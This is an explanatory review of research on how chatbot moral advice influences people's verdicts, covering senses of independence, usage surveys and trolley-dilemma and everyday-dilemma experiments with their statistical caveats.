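# AI moral advice and the independence of human moral judgment

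## What independent moral judgment means and why AI advice might reduce it

AI moral advice is a chatbot's answer to a question about right and wrong. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are conversational programs built on large language models, which are trained on text to produce replies. Psychologists and philosophers study how this advice affects the people who read it. One of their concerns is that if very many people take their moral questions to the same few models, they may all end up wrong about the same things.

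Most of the moral questions people ask chatbots are small. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) imagine a man called Jason, who wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party. His sister-in-law says this was disrespectful, and he isn't sure she is wrong, so he asks a chatbot. In earlier years he might have posted the story on a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who was at fault. He would have seen their votes split there, but the chatbot gives him only one reply. Ayad and Mitra modeled their test questions on divisive posts from that forum, where no verdict took more than 60% of the vote. They put 690 of these machine-written questions to four models, and none refused to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit judgment about 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often offered perspectives and suggestions without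 saying who was wrong.

Suppose Jason first thought he had done nothing wrong and now thinks he owes an apology. His moral verdict (his view of whether an act is right, wrong or permissible) has changed, possibly for the better. Whether he has also lost some independence depends on which of at least three meanings of "independence" we use.

### Three senses of independence

Two judges are *statistically* independent if, given the facts of a case, one judge's being wrong makes the other's being wrong no more likely. Write $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the events that judges 1 and 2 get the case wrong, and $F$ for its facts:

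$$P(E_1 \cap E_2 \mid F) = P(E_1 \mid F) \cdot P(E_2 \mid F)$$

Say each judge errs one time in five. If they are independent, both are wrong one time in twenty-five. If instead both repeat whatever the same chatbot tells them, and the chatbot also errs one time in five, both are wrong one time in five. Neither person has become a worse judge, but asking the second one no longer adds anything. This is correlated error: judges being wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. (The facts in $F$ are those of the quarrel, and the chatbot's reply is not among them. If it were, two people who copied the reply would come out as independent, trivially, because nothing would remain uncertain about either of them.)

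A moral judgment is *causally* independent of a source if the person formed it without that source. Causal independence is always relative to a particular source, since nobody forms moral views from nothing.

A moral judgment is *personally* independent if it rests on reasons the person understands. The opposite is deference, which means adopting a judgment because of who or what gave it, regardless of any reasons that came with it.

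People can reach moral judgments without AI and give their own reasons for them, yet still make the same mistakes. For example, two sisters who have never used a chatbot grew up in a house where nobody thought about how farm animals live. Each thinks hard for herself about what is morally acceptable to eat and can explain her view, but both fail to consider how the animals live.

Suppose two landlords ask the same chatbot whether it would be fair to keep a tenant's deposit. The chatbot correctly points out the promises made in the lease. Both landlords see why those promises matter, and each then weighs the tenant's hardship in his own way. Their verdicts are not causally independent, because the chatbot influenced both, but it passed on no mistakes, so any errors in the verdicts come from the landlords themselves.

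Finally, suppose one man does whatever his grandmother says, and a stranger in another country does whatever his priest says. Neither could explain why the verdicts he follows are right, so both lack personal independence. But because the grandmother and the priest have no connection to each other, the two men are no more likely to be wrong together than chance would predict.

The collective worry is that people's moral judgments will become less statistically independent of one another. Experiments mostly measure the causal effect of advice, by assigning it at random and comparing people's verdicts. Inferring a loss of statistical independence from that effect takes several more steps, some of which are open to doubt. Losing personal independence would matter even if only one person used a chatbot, because a person who defers may never come to understand why an act is wrong.

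### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has six premises.

1. Many people put moral questions to a small number of models.
2. The advice moves their verdicts.
3. People rarely notice the movement, and so do not discount it.
4. The shift lasts, or it affects what people do.
5. The advice is shared: different people with the same question get much the same answer, and so the same errors.
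6. Without the advice, people's verdicts would have been independent enough to offset those errors.

It follows that as more people consult the models, human judgment corrects less of what the models get wrong.

Premise 2 is the easiest to test. Researchers can advise one group in favor of an act and another against it, then compare the share of each group that endorses the act. The difference, in percentage points, is the advice effect. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second endorse the act, the effect is 15 points. Premise 3, about noticing, rules out an obvious remedy, since someone who knew that a reply had changed her verdict could correct for it.

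How much premise 4 matters depends on the setting. A juror decides once, so advice can change the verdict even if its influence wears off within days. But an influence that wears off has almost no effect on the slow drift of a whole society's opinions. There is already some evidence against the premise's claim about conduct. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in charitable giving between people who had talked the decision over with ChatGPT and people who had talked to nobody.

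Chatbots' behavior makes Premise 5 less obvious than it first seems. Maier and colleagues also found that ChatGPT recommended quite different donations in live conversation than when it was given only the question. An advisor that shifts its advice toward each user's views spreads fewer of its own errors, but it tends to repeat the errors users already hold.

Premise 6 is probably the most open to criticism. It relies on the jury theorem, the result that a majority verdict becomes more reliable as the number of independent, better-than-chance judges grows. But people shared schools, newspapers and churches long before they shared chatbots, so their verdicts were never fully independent. The argument can still hold if people's errors are less correlated than a shared advisor would make them, but how much less is an empirical question.

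If an AI model is a better moral judge than the people who consult it, copying its answers improves their judgments on average, even though those judgments are no longer independent of one another. The concern is about the cases the model gets wrong, because everyone who copies it then makes the same mistake.

### What counts as an error

The argument about error assumes that moral questions have right answers. Many philosophers and many other people think they do. To those who don't, the argument as stated may look empty.

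Part of the worry about AI moral advice requires only fairly modest assumptions about morality. Moral verdicts rest on factual beliefs, and a chatbot that has heard only one person's side of a quarrel can be wrong about what happened. Someone who thinks morality is relative to each person's own standards can also accept that people make moral mistakes, because they can reach verdicts that they would reject by those standards on fuller reflection. A relativist therefore also has reason to worry if a million people drift in the same direction toward verdicts they would reject on reflection.

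A thorough skeptic needs a different version of the argument, in which AI advice reduces the variety of moral views. A society in which people answer moral questions in many ways has more options in view, and more people able to explain each one, than a society whose members have settled on the answers a few models usually give. The skeptic should be bothered by convergence that comes from an accident of how a few companies trained their models, rather than from arguments that persuaded people. Convergence isn't bad in itself, and hardly anyone regrets that opinions about slavery converged.

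Research on religion suggests what such an accident might look like. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) reports that a consortium of researchers at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities examined models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They described an "omissive bias" in which replies to moral and personal questions leave out religious perspectives that many users might reasonably expect. For example, David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young, says in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) that the systems encourage people to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, a rabbi or an imam. All four universities have religious affiliations and so some stake in the finding, and a secular reader may see nothing missing. Still, if the major models share an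 omission, users can't avoid it by switching between them.

### How many people ask

Good estimates of how many people ask chatbots about right and wrong are hard to find. Most surveys measure related uses, such as personal advice or emotional support. Those uses include questions like "should I quit my job?", which is not a moral question for most people who ask it.

Overall chatbot use is easier to measure. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that roughly one in four used them daily. In the same survey, 44% of adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 6% Claude (The Next Web, 2026). The market is concentrated, so the "few models" half of premise 1 is probably true.

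Estimates of how many people use AI for *personal* advice depend on who was surveyed and what the question covered. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice* found in July 2025 that 18% of British adults aged up to 75 had used AI for advice on personal problems. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a higher figure, 31%, but it covers only regular users of language models and includes emotional support as well as help with decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. That question included companionship and social interaction, which need not involve advice.

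People who do ask AI for advice seem to find it helpful. In an October 2026 Social Market Foundation poll, more than half of the adults who had taken personal or relationship questions to AI found it more helpful than friends or family, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as "Asking" and describes this as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor, but that category is far too broad to show anything about moral advice.

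The best evidence on how often people ask AI for moral advice comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The researchers examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In about 6% of them, the user wanted guidance on what to do in their own life. They sorted these conversations into nine domains, including ethics. The four largest (health, career, relationships and personal finance) made up 76%, and the smallest of these made up 11%. Ethics therefore accounted for less than 11% of the guidance conversations, or less than about 0.7% of all conversations.

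That upper limit understates moral advice-seeking, perhaps by a lot. The researchers classified each conversation by its most prominent topic, so Jason's would almost certainly have counted as "relationships". They also left out requests for opinions in general terms, which presumably include questions like whether euthanasia is wrong.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that treat a model as an authority on subjective personal questions. This use ranges from handing over moral and other value judgments to handing over decisions. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, it rose between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. They also analyzed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who were often unaware that they used chatbots this way and unhappy to find out. The sample is small, but if their unawareness is typical, surveys that rely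 on people's own reports will underestimate this use.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often. This surprised some people, since religious institutions have been openly wary of AI. In two samples of about 350 people each, from March and September 2025, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, and the link held after adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics. Self-rated religiousness had somewhat weaker correlations with seeking advice, at 0.21 and 0.27.

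A general habit of asking for advice seems to explain most of the link between being religious and asking chatbots moral questions. Religious participants took moral questions to all sorts of sources more often, and people who consult many sources also consult chatbots. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral matters explained a smaller part of the link, and the belief that morality is objective explained almost none of it. These are survey correlations, so they can't show that religion causes anyone to ask.

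Consulting several sources matters for premise 1 because a chatbot does less to align people's errors when they also ask others, such as a priest or a brother. In Anthropic's data, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, and the true share is surely higher, since people don't have to tell a chatbot whom else they have asked.

### Willingness to take the advice

People may ask a chatbot for moral advice and then ignore it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) studied how willing people are to take such advice, using twenty letters to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. They gave GPT-4, now an old model, one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his style and had it answer the same letters.

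Readers in a 2023 pilot rated GPT-4's advice and the alternative about equally useful, without knowing who had written each reply. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Most of that preference came from laypeople recruited online, who picked it 59.6% of the time, while MBA students split almost evenly. A panel of clergy and academics picked it 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them took part in that comparison, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

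The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups. One group saw only the letters and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. A second group read both replies, correctly labeled, and preferred the AI's 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same replies without labels and preferred the AI's 53.7% of the time.

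The groups behind the jump from 27% to 47% answered different questions, as the researchers acknowledge. The first group said whom they would want to hear from, and the others said which text was more useful to the letter writer. Someone could consistently want to talk to a person and still find the AI's text more useful, so the jump doesn't establish that people warm to AI once they see how good it is, though the researchers lean toward that interpretation. The comparison between labeled and unlabeled replies doesn't have this problem. There, the AI label lowered the AI's share by about seven points, which shows real but small resistance to AI.

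In four of the twenty dilemmas the pattern reversed, and people liked the AI option less after reading its reply. These letters were less emotional (one was about moving someone's unattended beach gear), and Appiah gave a clear instruction while GPT-4 stayed abstract. Four cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that readers may want to be told what to do, which would be bad for their independence whether the advisor is a person or an AI.

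A newspaper columnist is also a shared advisor, since all of Appiah's readers see the same answer. Cheng and colleagues contrast chatbots with older oracles, which were hard to reach and rarely gave advice specific to one person's situation. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that he stopped reading the column after the experiment because he might as well ask ChatGPT. He said Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through broad training. If Appiah is right, the advice appeals to people partly because it reflects that average, which should trouble anyone who cares about variety.

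### The switch and bridge dilemmas

Meincke and colleagues measured which advice people preferred, but did not test whether it changed anyone's mind about the act itself. To test that, researchers want yes-or-no questions that people disagree on and can't settle by looking something up. They usually choose two thought experiments from moral philosophy. In the *switch* dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *bridge* dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push one person off a footbridge into its path.

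Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing, even though both result in one death instead of five. Psychologists describe the difference using two inclinations, which they measure and which people have to varying degrees. A utilitarian inclination is a tendency to judge acts by their total outcome, and it favors sacrificing the one person in both cases. A deontological inclination is a tendency to judge acts by rules against harming, and it weighs most heavily against pushing.

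The pair of trolley dilemmas is convenient for experimenters because advice in favor of the sacrifice matches the majority view in one case and goes against it in the other. A 2023 experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice used both. But these dilemmas are very unlike the case of Jason's T-shirt, and Ayad and Mitra left such cases out of their own test because people rarely bring them to a chatbot. There is also no agreed right answer to the bridge dilemma, so an experiment can show that advice changed people's judgments but not whether it brought them closer to the truth.

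Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect AI advisors to make utilitarian choices and trust them less when they do (University of Kent, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*). A chatbot that recommends the push therefore faces this distrust as well as the majority's verdict against pushing.

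## How far chatbot advice moves a moral verdict

Many of the experiments on premise 2, that advice moves people's verdicts, build on the design of *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). On December 14, 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, using several wordings and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and did not try to measure how often ChatGPT took each side.

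A week later, the researchers recruited 1,851 US residents online. Each person read either the switch or the bridge dilemma, along with a screenshot of one of the six answers, and then gave a verdict. Some were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human." Others read the same text credited to a moral advisor, with every reference to ChatGPT removed. The researchers randomly assigned people to 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, three versions of each, and two supposed sources.

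The bridge dilemma gave the most striking result. These are the shares of people who endorsed pushing the stranger:

| Text credited to | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| A moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

Advice from ChatGPT turned a majority against pushing into a majority for it, a difference of 38 points. Krügel and colleagues report a test statistic of 5.37 for this comparison, which implies a standard error of about 7 points (38 divided by 5.37). The true effect for people like the participants therefore probably lies between 24 and 52 points. Even 24 points is a large effect for a few sentences of text. The effect was smaller but still clear on the switch dilemma.

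The researchers say the advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot. That seems fair for the switch dilemma, but on the bridge dilemma the effect was 17 points smaller when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT (p = 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). The label may well have reduced the effect by about a third, though it certainly didn't eliminate it.

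By May 2023 ChatGPT no longer took sides on the trolley case, and few of the participants can have had much experience with it, since it was only three weeks old when the experiment took place. The experiment is still worth examining closely because later researchers copied its design, along with some of its problems.

### What the advice effect measures

Each participant in this experiment gave only one verdict, after reading the advice, so the data can be used to compare groups but not to tell whether anyone changed their mind. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll said that a significant number of participants changed their position after reading ChatGPT's arguments. They may have, but confirming it would require knowing their verdicts before they read the advice.

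The advice effect ($A$) does reveal something about individuals, though, if we assume that advice never pushes anyone toward the opposite verdict. Under that assumption, 25% of people here would endorse pushing whatever the advice, 37% would reject it whatever the advice, and the remaining 38%, the followers, would give whichever verdict the chatbot recommended. If a few people do react against advice, each of them cancels out one follower in the subtraction, so the true share of followers is higher than $A$. $A$ is therefore a minimum estimate of the share of followers, which matters for the argument about shared errors because followers would repeat the advisor's mistakes.

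Many of these followers may have received advice that matched the verdict they would have reached anyway. Measuring how many verdicts the advice changed, and in which direction, requires a group that receives no advice, which Krügel and colleagues did not have. If only about a quarter of their participants would have endorsed pushing without advice, then the advice against it had almost no effect, and the advice in favor persuaded more than a third of the people who read it. If 45% would have endorsed it, the two kinds of advice were about equally effective. The first possibility is more alarming, because it would mean that chatbot advice led many people to abandon a widely shared moral view.

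### The excluded participants

The results above come from 767 of the 1,851 participants. Two multiple-choice questions at the end of the survey asked who had advised them and what the advice was, and the researchers excluded the 59% who got either answer wrong. They had registered this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to improve their results. The rule also makes sense, since someone who never took in the advice can't tell us much about its influence.

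The order of the questions is a problem. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), a preprint of the same study, reproduces the questionnaire screen by screen. Participants read the advice, gave their verdict, and later had to identify the advice. Whether people remember advice correctly may depend on whether they agreed with it. Someone who has just endorsed pushing might find it easier to recall that the advisor favored pushing, or might guess that it did.

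Excluding people who fail the memory questions could create a large apparent advice effect where none exists. In a made-up example, advice has no effect, and 40% of people endorse pushing regardless of which advice they read. Half of those whose verdict matches the advice pass the memory questions, but only 30% of those whose verdict conflicts with it do. Among all people advised to push, 20% endorse pushing and pass, and 18% reject it and pass, so endorsers make up 53% of those who remain. Among all people advised against pushing, the figures are 12% and 30%, so endorsers make up 29% of those who remain. The exclusions alone produce an advice effect of 24 points. They keep about 40% of the sample, similar to the share kept in the real study.

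There is no evidence that memory worked this way in the real study, and the tendency would have to be quite strong to explain all 38 points. Even without a memory problem, the exclusions could make the effect look larger than it was across all participants. If the people who failed the questions had ignored the advice completely, the overall effect would be about 41% of 38 points, or roughly 16. As an estimate of the effect in real use, the higher figure may be closer, provided the memory problem is small, because people who put their own question to a chatbot presumably read the reply.

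Participants also judged only versions of one dilemma, whether to sacrifice one person to save five, so the experiment can't show whether advice would have the same influence on a question about a broken promise.

### A study in Japan with a no-advice group

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tried to fill some of these gaps. In January 2024, he gave both dilemmas to 111 Japanese adults without any advice. Of these, 50.5% thought it was right to pull the lever in the switch dilemma, and 22.5% thought it was right to push someone in the bridge dilemma.

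The main study followed three weeks later with 1,814 new participants, who each faced one of four tasks. Two were the trolley dilemmas. The third was a choice between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year, and the fourth was a choice between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Each participant received advice for one of the options, credited to either ChatGPT or an expert. This time the researcher asked GPT-4 to argue for each side, then used ratings from eight students to pick texts of similar persuasiveness.

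Ikeda found that verdicts on the switch dilemma moved toward the advice, regardless of which side it took or who supposedly gave it, but found no significant effect on the bridge dilemma. This is nearly the opposite of the US result, where the effect was strongest on the bridge dilemma.

The small number of participants doesn't fully explain the bridge result. Each of the sixteen conditions had about 113 people, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of around 11 points. An effect of 38 points would have been obvious, but one of 8 or 10 could have gone undetected.

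The difference between Ikeda's results in Japan and those of the US study can be seen without a no-advice condition, contrary to his claim that it came to light only because he had one. In the US, people advised to push gave very different verdicts from people advised not to, whereas in Japan the two groups did not differ significantly. The no-advice sample is useful for showing which direction the advice moves people. It is an imperfect comparison, though, because those 111 people answered all four tasks and several other questionnaires, and participants were not randomly assigned to the studies.

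So something else must explain the different results. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not affect verdicts that come from strong negative feelings, such as horror at pushing a man to his death. But the Americans presumably felt the same horror, and their verdicts moved most on this dilemma. He also suggests that Japanese people may be especially hard to argue out of such feelings, but a later Japanese experiment, described below, makes that doubtful. There is also some broader evidence against a purely cultural explanation. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries tended to adjust their judgments toward an AI's advice, even though they trusted human advisors more.

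Another possible explanation is that when only 22.5% of people favor an act, few are uncertain enough for advice to sway them. The surgeon task counts against this. Ikeda designed it so that about the same share of people (21.6%) would pick the less popular option, the male surgeon with less experience. Advice in his favor raised that share, whether it came from ChatGPT or a medical expert. So advice can sway people even when most of them start on one side, although a preference about a surgeon's sex is very different from a judgment about a man's death.

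The exclusions seem to me the most underrated difference between the studies. The US researchers analyzed only people who could identify the advice, while Ikeda kept everyone.

Inattentive readers would dilute any effect, and if people remember advice better when they agree with it, the US figures are too high as well. This would explain why the Japanese effects were smaller overall, but not why an effect remained only in the switch dilemma. The advice texts also differed. The Japanese advice in favor of the sacrifice was a brief statement of utilitarianism, which may have seemed adequate to justify pulling a lever but too weak to justify pushing a man off a bridge.

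### Whether advice works equally well in both directions

Another study with a no-advice group, this one randomly assigned, found that the direction of the advice mattered a great deal. Wolff (2026) recruited 1,168 German speakers, most of them students, for *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg. They faced nine dilemmas in random order, with advice attributed to ChatGPT, advice attributed to a human moral expert, or no advice. ChatGPT wrote all of the advice, and each piece included a short explanation.

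Rule-based advice attributed to the AI multiplied the odds of choosing the rule-based option by 1.75, which for a typical person and dilemma raised the probability from about 42% to 56%. The same advice attributed to a human expert had almost exactly the same effect. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect, whether it was attributed to the AI or the expert.

However, the nine cases included two easy, non-moral comparisons: a choice between a train and a bus, and a choice about taking a scenic route. Both stayed in the main analysis, so the 14 points partly reflect advice about travel. Wolff dropped a third non-moral case because nearly everyone gave the same answer.

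People's wariness of utilitarian advisors, which the University of Kent described, might explain why such advice had little effect. Participants in the 12-country study also adjusted their judgments more when the AI's advice was deontological. But utilitarian advice sometimes works. It would be hard to explain why 63% of the Americans endorsed pushing unless advice to push had persuaded many of them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked with a model built to reason from outcomes also had stronger utilitarian inclinations afterward than a control group. Advice to follow a rule seems more likely to persuade, but its advantage varies too much between studies to quantify.

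### Changing a verdict already given

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues at Kobe University asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 to rate the sacrifice in both dilemmas on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate." An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing a counterargument to it. The participant read the counterargument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

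In the switch dilemma, 32% of participants moved to the other side of the scale, and in the bridge dilemma 37% did. The researchers had expected people to change sides less often in the bridge dilemma, for the same reason that Ikeda gave, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The participants were Japanese, so the result bears directly on the cultural explanation for the earlier null finding. Before the counterargument, 35 of the 130 approved of pushing and 95 did not. Afterward, 48 reversed their verdicts. Even if all 35 approvers were among them, at least 13 of the 95 who had rejected pushing must have come to approve of it, and the true number is probably higher. This suggests that at least some Japanese people will accept an argument for pushing when they have to read it aloud in front of an experimenter.

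Older people reversed their verdicts more often than younger people did, by 39% to 23% in the switch dilemma and 41% to 32% in the bridge dilemma. The difference across both dilemmas was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but older people's ratings shifted significantly further in the switch dilemma. Among the older participants, those who reversed their verdicts in the bridge dilemma had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests. The effect of age is hard to separate from that of familiarity, since 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older group.

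In both cases, people who found the dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their verdict. On the switch dilemma, so were people with low confidence in their first verdict. General trust in AI did not predict reversals. Ikeda similarly found that people who habitually struggle with decisions were more likely to report that advice had changed theirs, while trust in AI made no difference. These results fit the idea that people use advice to get out of a hard choice, regardless of who offers it.

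### Comparing the sizes

Tamura and colleagues compare their reversal rates of 32% and 37% with an older finding from research on advice, that people typically give others' advice a weight of only 20% to 30%. The two kinds of percentage measure different things, so the slightly higher reversal rates don't show that the chatbot had more influence than advice usually does.

Weight of advice normally comes from tasks in which people estimate a quantity, and it measures how far they move toward the advisor's figure:

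$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advisor's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If someone guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, hears 20,000 from an advisor and settles on 12,500, they have moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 25%. A reversal rate is the share of people who switch from one verdict to the other, regardless of how far their judgment moved.

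The same weight on advice can produce almost any reversal rate, depending on people's initial answers. If a counterargument in favor of pushing is treated as advice to answer 6 on the six-point scale, and everyone gives it a weight of 25%, a person who started at 3, "somewhat inappropriate," moves to 3.75. That rounds to 4 and so counts as a reversal, while a move from 1 to 2.25 does not. The reversal rate would be 100% if everyone started at 3 and 0% if everyone started at 1. A reversal rate above 30% could therefore occur whether people give the chatbot less weight than they usually give advice, the same weight, or more.

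The reversal rate is easier to compare with the advice effect. Let $q$ be the share who endorse the act at first, $r_e$ the share of those endorsers who reverse when they hear the case against it, and $r_r$ the share of rejecters who reverse when they hear the case for it. Assume that advice people already agree with leaves them where they are. Advising everyone for the act would then give $q + (1-q)r_r$ endorsements, and advising everyone against it would give $q(1-r_e)$. The difference is

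$$A = q\,r_e + (1-q)\,r_r$$

which is just the overall reversal rate. On this reckoning the 37% in Kobe corresponds to an advice effect of 37 points, nearly the same as the 38 points in the US.

The match is partly luck. People are probably more reluctant to change an answer they have already committed to, which would lower the Kobe figure. Other things would raise it: an experimenter was in the room, the video made it plain that the AI disagreed, and some people change their answer when asked the same hard question twice. Tamura and colleagues had no group that answered twice without hearing a counterargument, and none that heard one from a human, so they can't separate these influences from the chatbot's.

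### Everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others instead of the trolley cases. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In another, someone has promised to attend a birthday party and then finds that a favorite band is playing at the same time.

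Their first experiment gave 189 people in the UK six such dilemmas, with four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from "Frederick Shields," a philosopher with a PhD. Participants answered on a 100-point slider running from the selfish option to the considerate one. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read considerate advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, but his name made no significant difference to how far they followed the advice.

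The second experiment, with 490 people, recorded verdicts before and after the advice. In between, participants asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless answers, and it answered one question about lazy teammates by recommending daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. All participants then saw sensible advice on the original dilemma under AdviceAI's name. Selfish advice moved the average verdict about 18 points toward the selfish option, and considerate advice moved it 6 to 11 points the other way. People who had received useless answers rated AdviceAI far lower, but its advice influenced them about as much as everyone else.

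These figures probably overstate how much advice influences everyday questions. In the first experiment, among people who believed that the advice came from an AI, it made a significant difference on only three of the six dilemmas, and the birthday party was not one of them. The researchers built the second experiment around two of those three because they needed cases where advice worked. That choice is reasonable for studying why advice persuades, but it makes the results a poor estimate of the average effect. In the third experiment, which varied the reasons given for selfish advice, the shift was only about 8 points among people who didn't receive absurd reasons.

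The slider also measures how far answers moved, not how many people changed their verdict. In that third experiment, the average answer was 25 points to the considerate side of the middle before the advice and 17 points after it. The typical participant still thought one should keep the promise, but with less conviction. A shift like this changes a yes-or-no verdict only for people who were already near the middle. The initial lean may also explain why selfish advice looked stronger than considerate advice, since people who already lean toward the considerate option have more room to move away from it.

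In a second study, Wolff asked for yes-or-no decisions on twenty everyday dilemmas and found that both selfish and considerate advice significantly influenced the decisions. The lopsided pattern from the earlier dilemmas did not recur. In another study in the dissertation, participants decided first and then received advice, and their decisions became much less stable when the advice opposed them. Opposing advice had this effect on everyday decisions generally, but in the life-and-death dilemmas it mainly affected utilitarian decisions.

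Hardly any of these experiments found a reliable difference between an AI's influence and a human's. The follow-up study *Justification optional*, with 1,269 people, likewise found that advice from a chatbot and from a human moral advisor worked in much the same way. A chatbot therefore appears to be about as persuasive as a human advisor, but far more people can consult it.

Wolff also gave participants advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, people mostly followed the advice. When they disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, with no general preference for either source. A second opinion can therefore reduce a chatbot's influence on someone's verdict, but only if it differs from the chatbot's. It is less likely to differ if the person giving it has asked the same chatbot.

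## Whether people notice the influence and whether reasons carry it

According to premise 3, people rarely notice when advice has moved their verdict, so they don't correct for it. The simplest way to check is to ask them. After participants in the 2023 trolley experiment gave their verdicts, Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, and 80% said yes.

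These answers yield a hypothetical verdict for each person. Someone who endorsed pushing counts as endorsing it without advice if they answered yes, and as rejecting it if they answered no. The advice was assigned at random, so if people could see its influence on them, their hypothetical verdicts should have been about the same whichever advice they read. But in these verdicts, people advised in favor of the sacrifice still endorsed it more often than people advised against it, in both dilemmas and whether or not they knew the advice came from ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimated the influence and adopted ChatGPT's arbitrary stance as their own.

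### Who admits to being influenced

The 80% figure is no sign of blindness on its own, because people with perfect self-knowledge would have given a similar one. On the bridge dilemma, 63% of those whom ChatGPT advised to push endorsed pushing, against 25% of those whom it advised not to. Let $b$ be the percentage who would have endorsed it without advice, and assume again that nobody reacts against advice. Then the advice to push changed the verdicts of $63-b$ percent of one group, and the advice against it changed the verdicts of $b-25$ percent of the other. With groups of equal size, the average is

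$$\frac{(63-b)+(b-25)}{2}=19$$

whatever $b$ is. So 81% of these people could truthfully have said that they would have judged the same way. (The match is rough, since the 80% covers both dilemmas and both supposed sources.)

The hypothetical verdicts are better evidence, because they depend on which people admitted to being influenced. The 38-point gap would have almost vanished if the fifth who admitted it were the people whose verdicts had changed, and would have shrunk to about 23 points if they were a random fifth. Krügel and colleagues found that the gap shrank only for bridge advice credited to a human moral advisor. In the other three comparisons, people's answers seem to have contained little or no information about whose verdict the advice had changed.

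The exception may have arisen because bridge advice had its largest effect under the human label, so there was more influence to notice. But people may also find it easier to admit to following a moral advisor than a chatbot. If so, some of those who read advice labeled as ChatGPT's noticed its influence and preferred not to say so.

Other features of the test also make it weak evidence that people failed to notice the influence. Participants were asked only after their verdict whether they would have judged the same way without the advice. Answering no meant admitting that a few sentences on a screen had decided whether they thought a man should die, and most people like to appear consistent. Someone who has been persuaded may also find it hard to reconstruct a view she never stated. Either effect would make the hypothetical verdicts follow the advice, even among people who knew it had affected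 them. A stricter test would record a verdict before the advice and later pay people to recall it accurately.

Participants were more likely to see influence in others than in themselves. When asked the same question about the other participants, 67% said that those people would have judged the same way without advice. Separately, 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. The 67% is the share of participants who gave that answer, not an estimate of how many others the advice had swayed, so it can't be checked against the actual number. The result is consistent both with people not noticing the influence on themselves and with their being reluctant to admit it.

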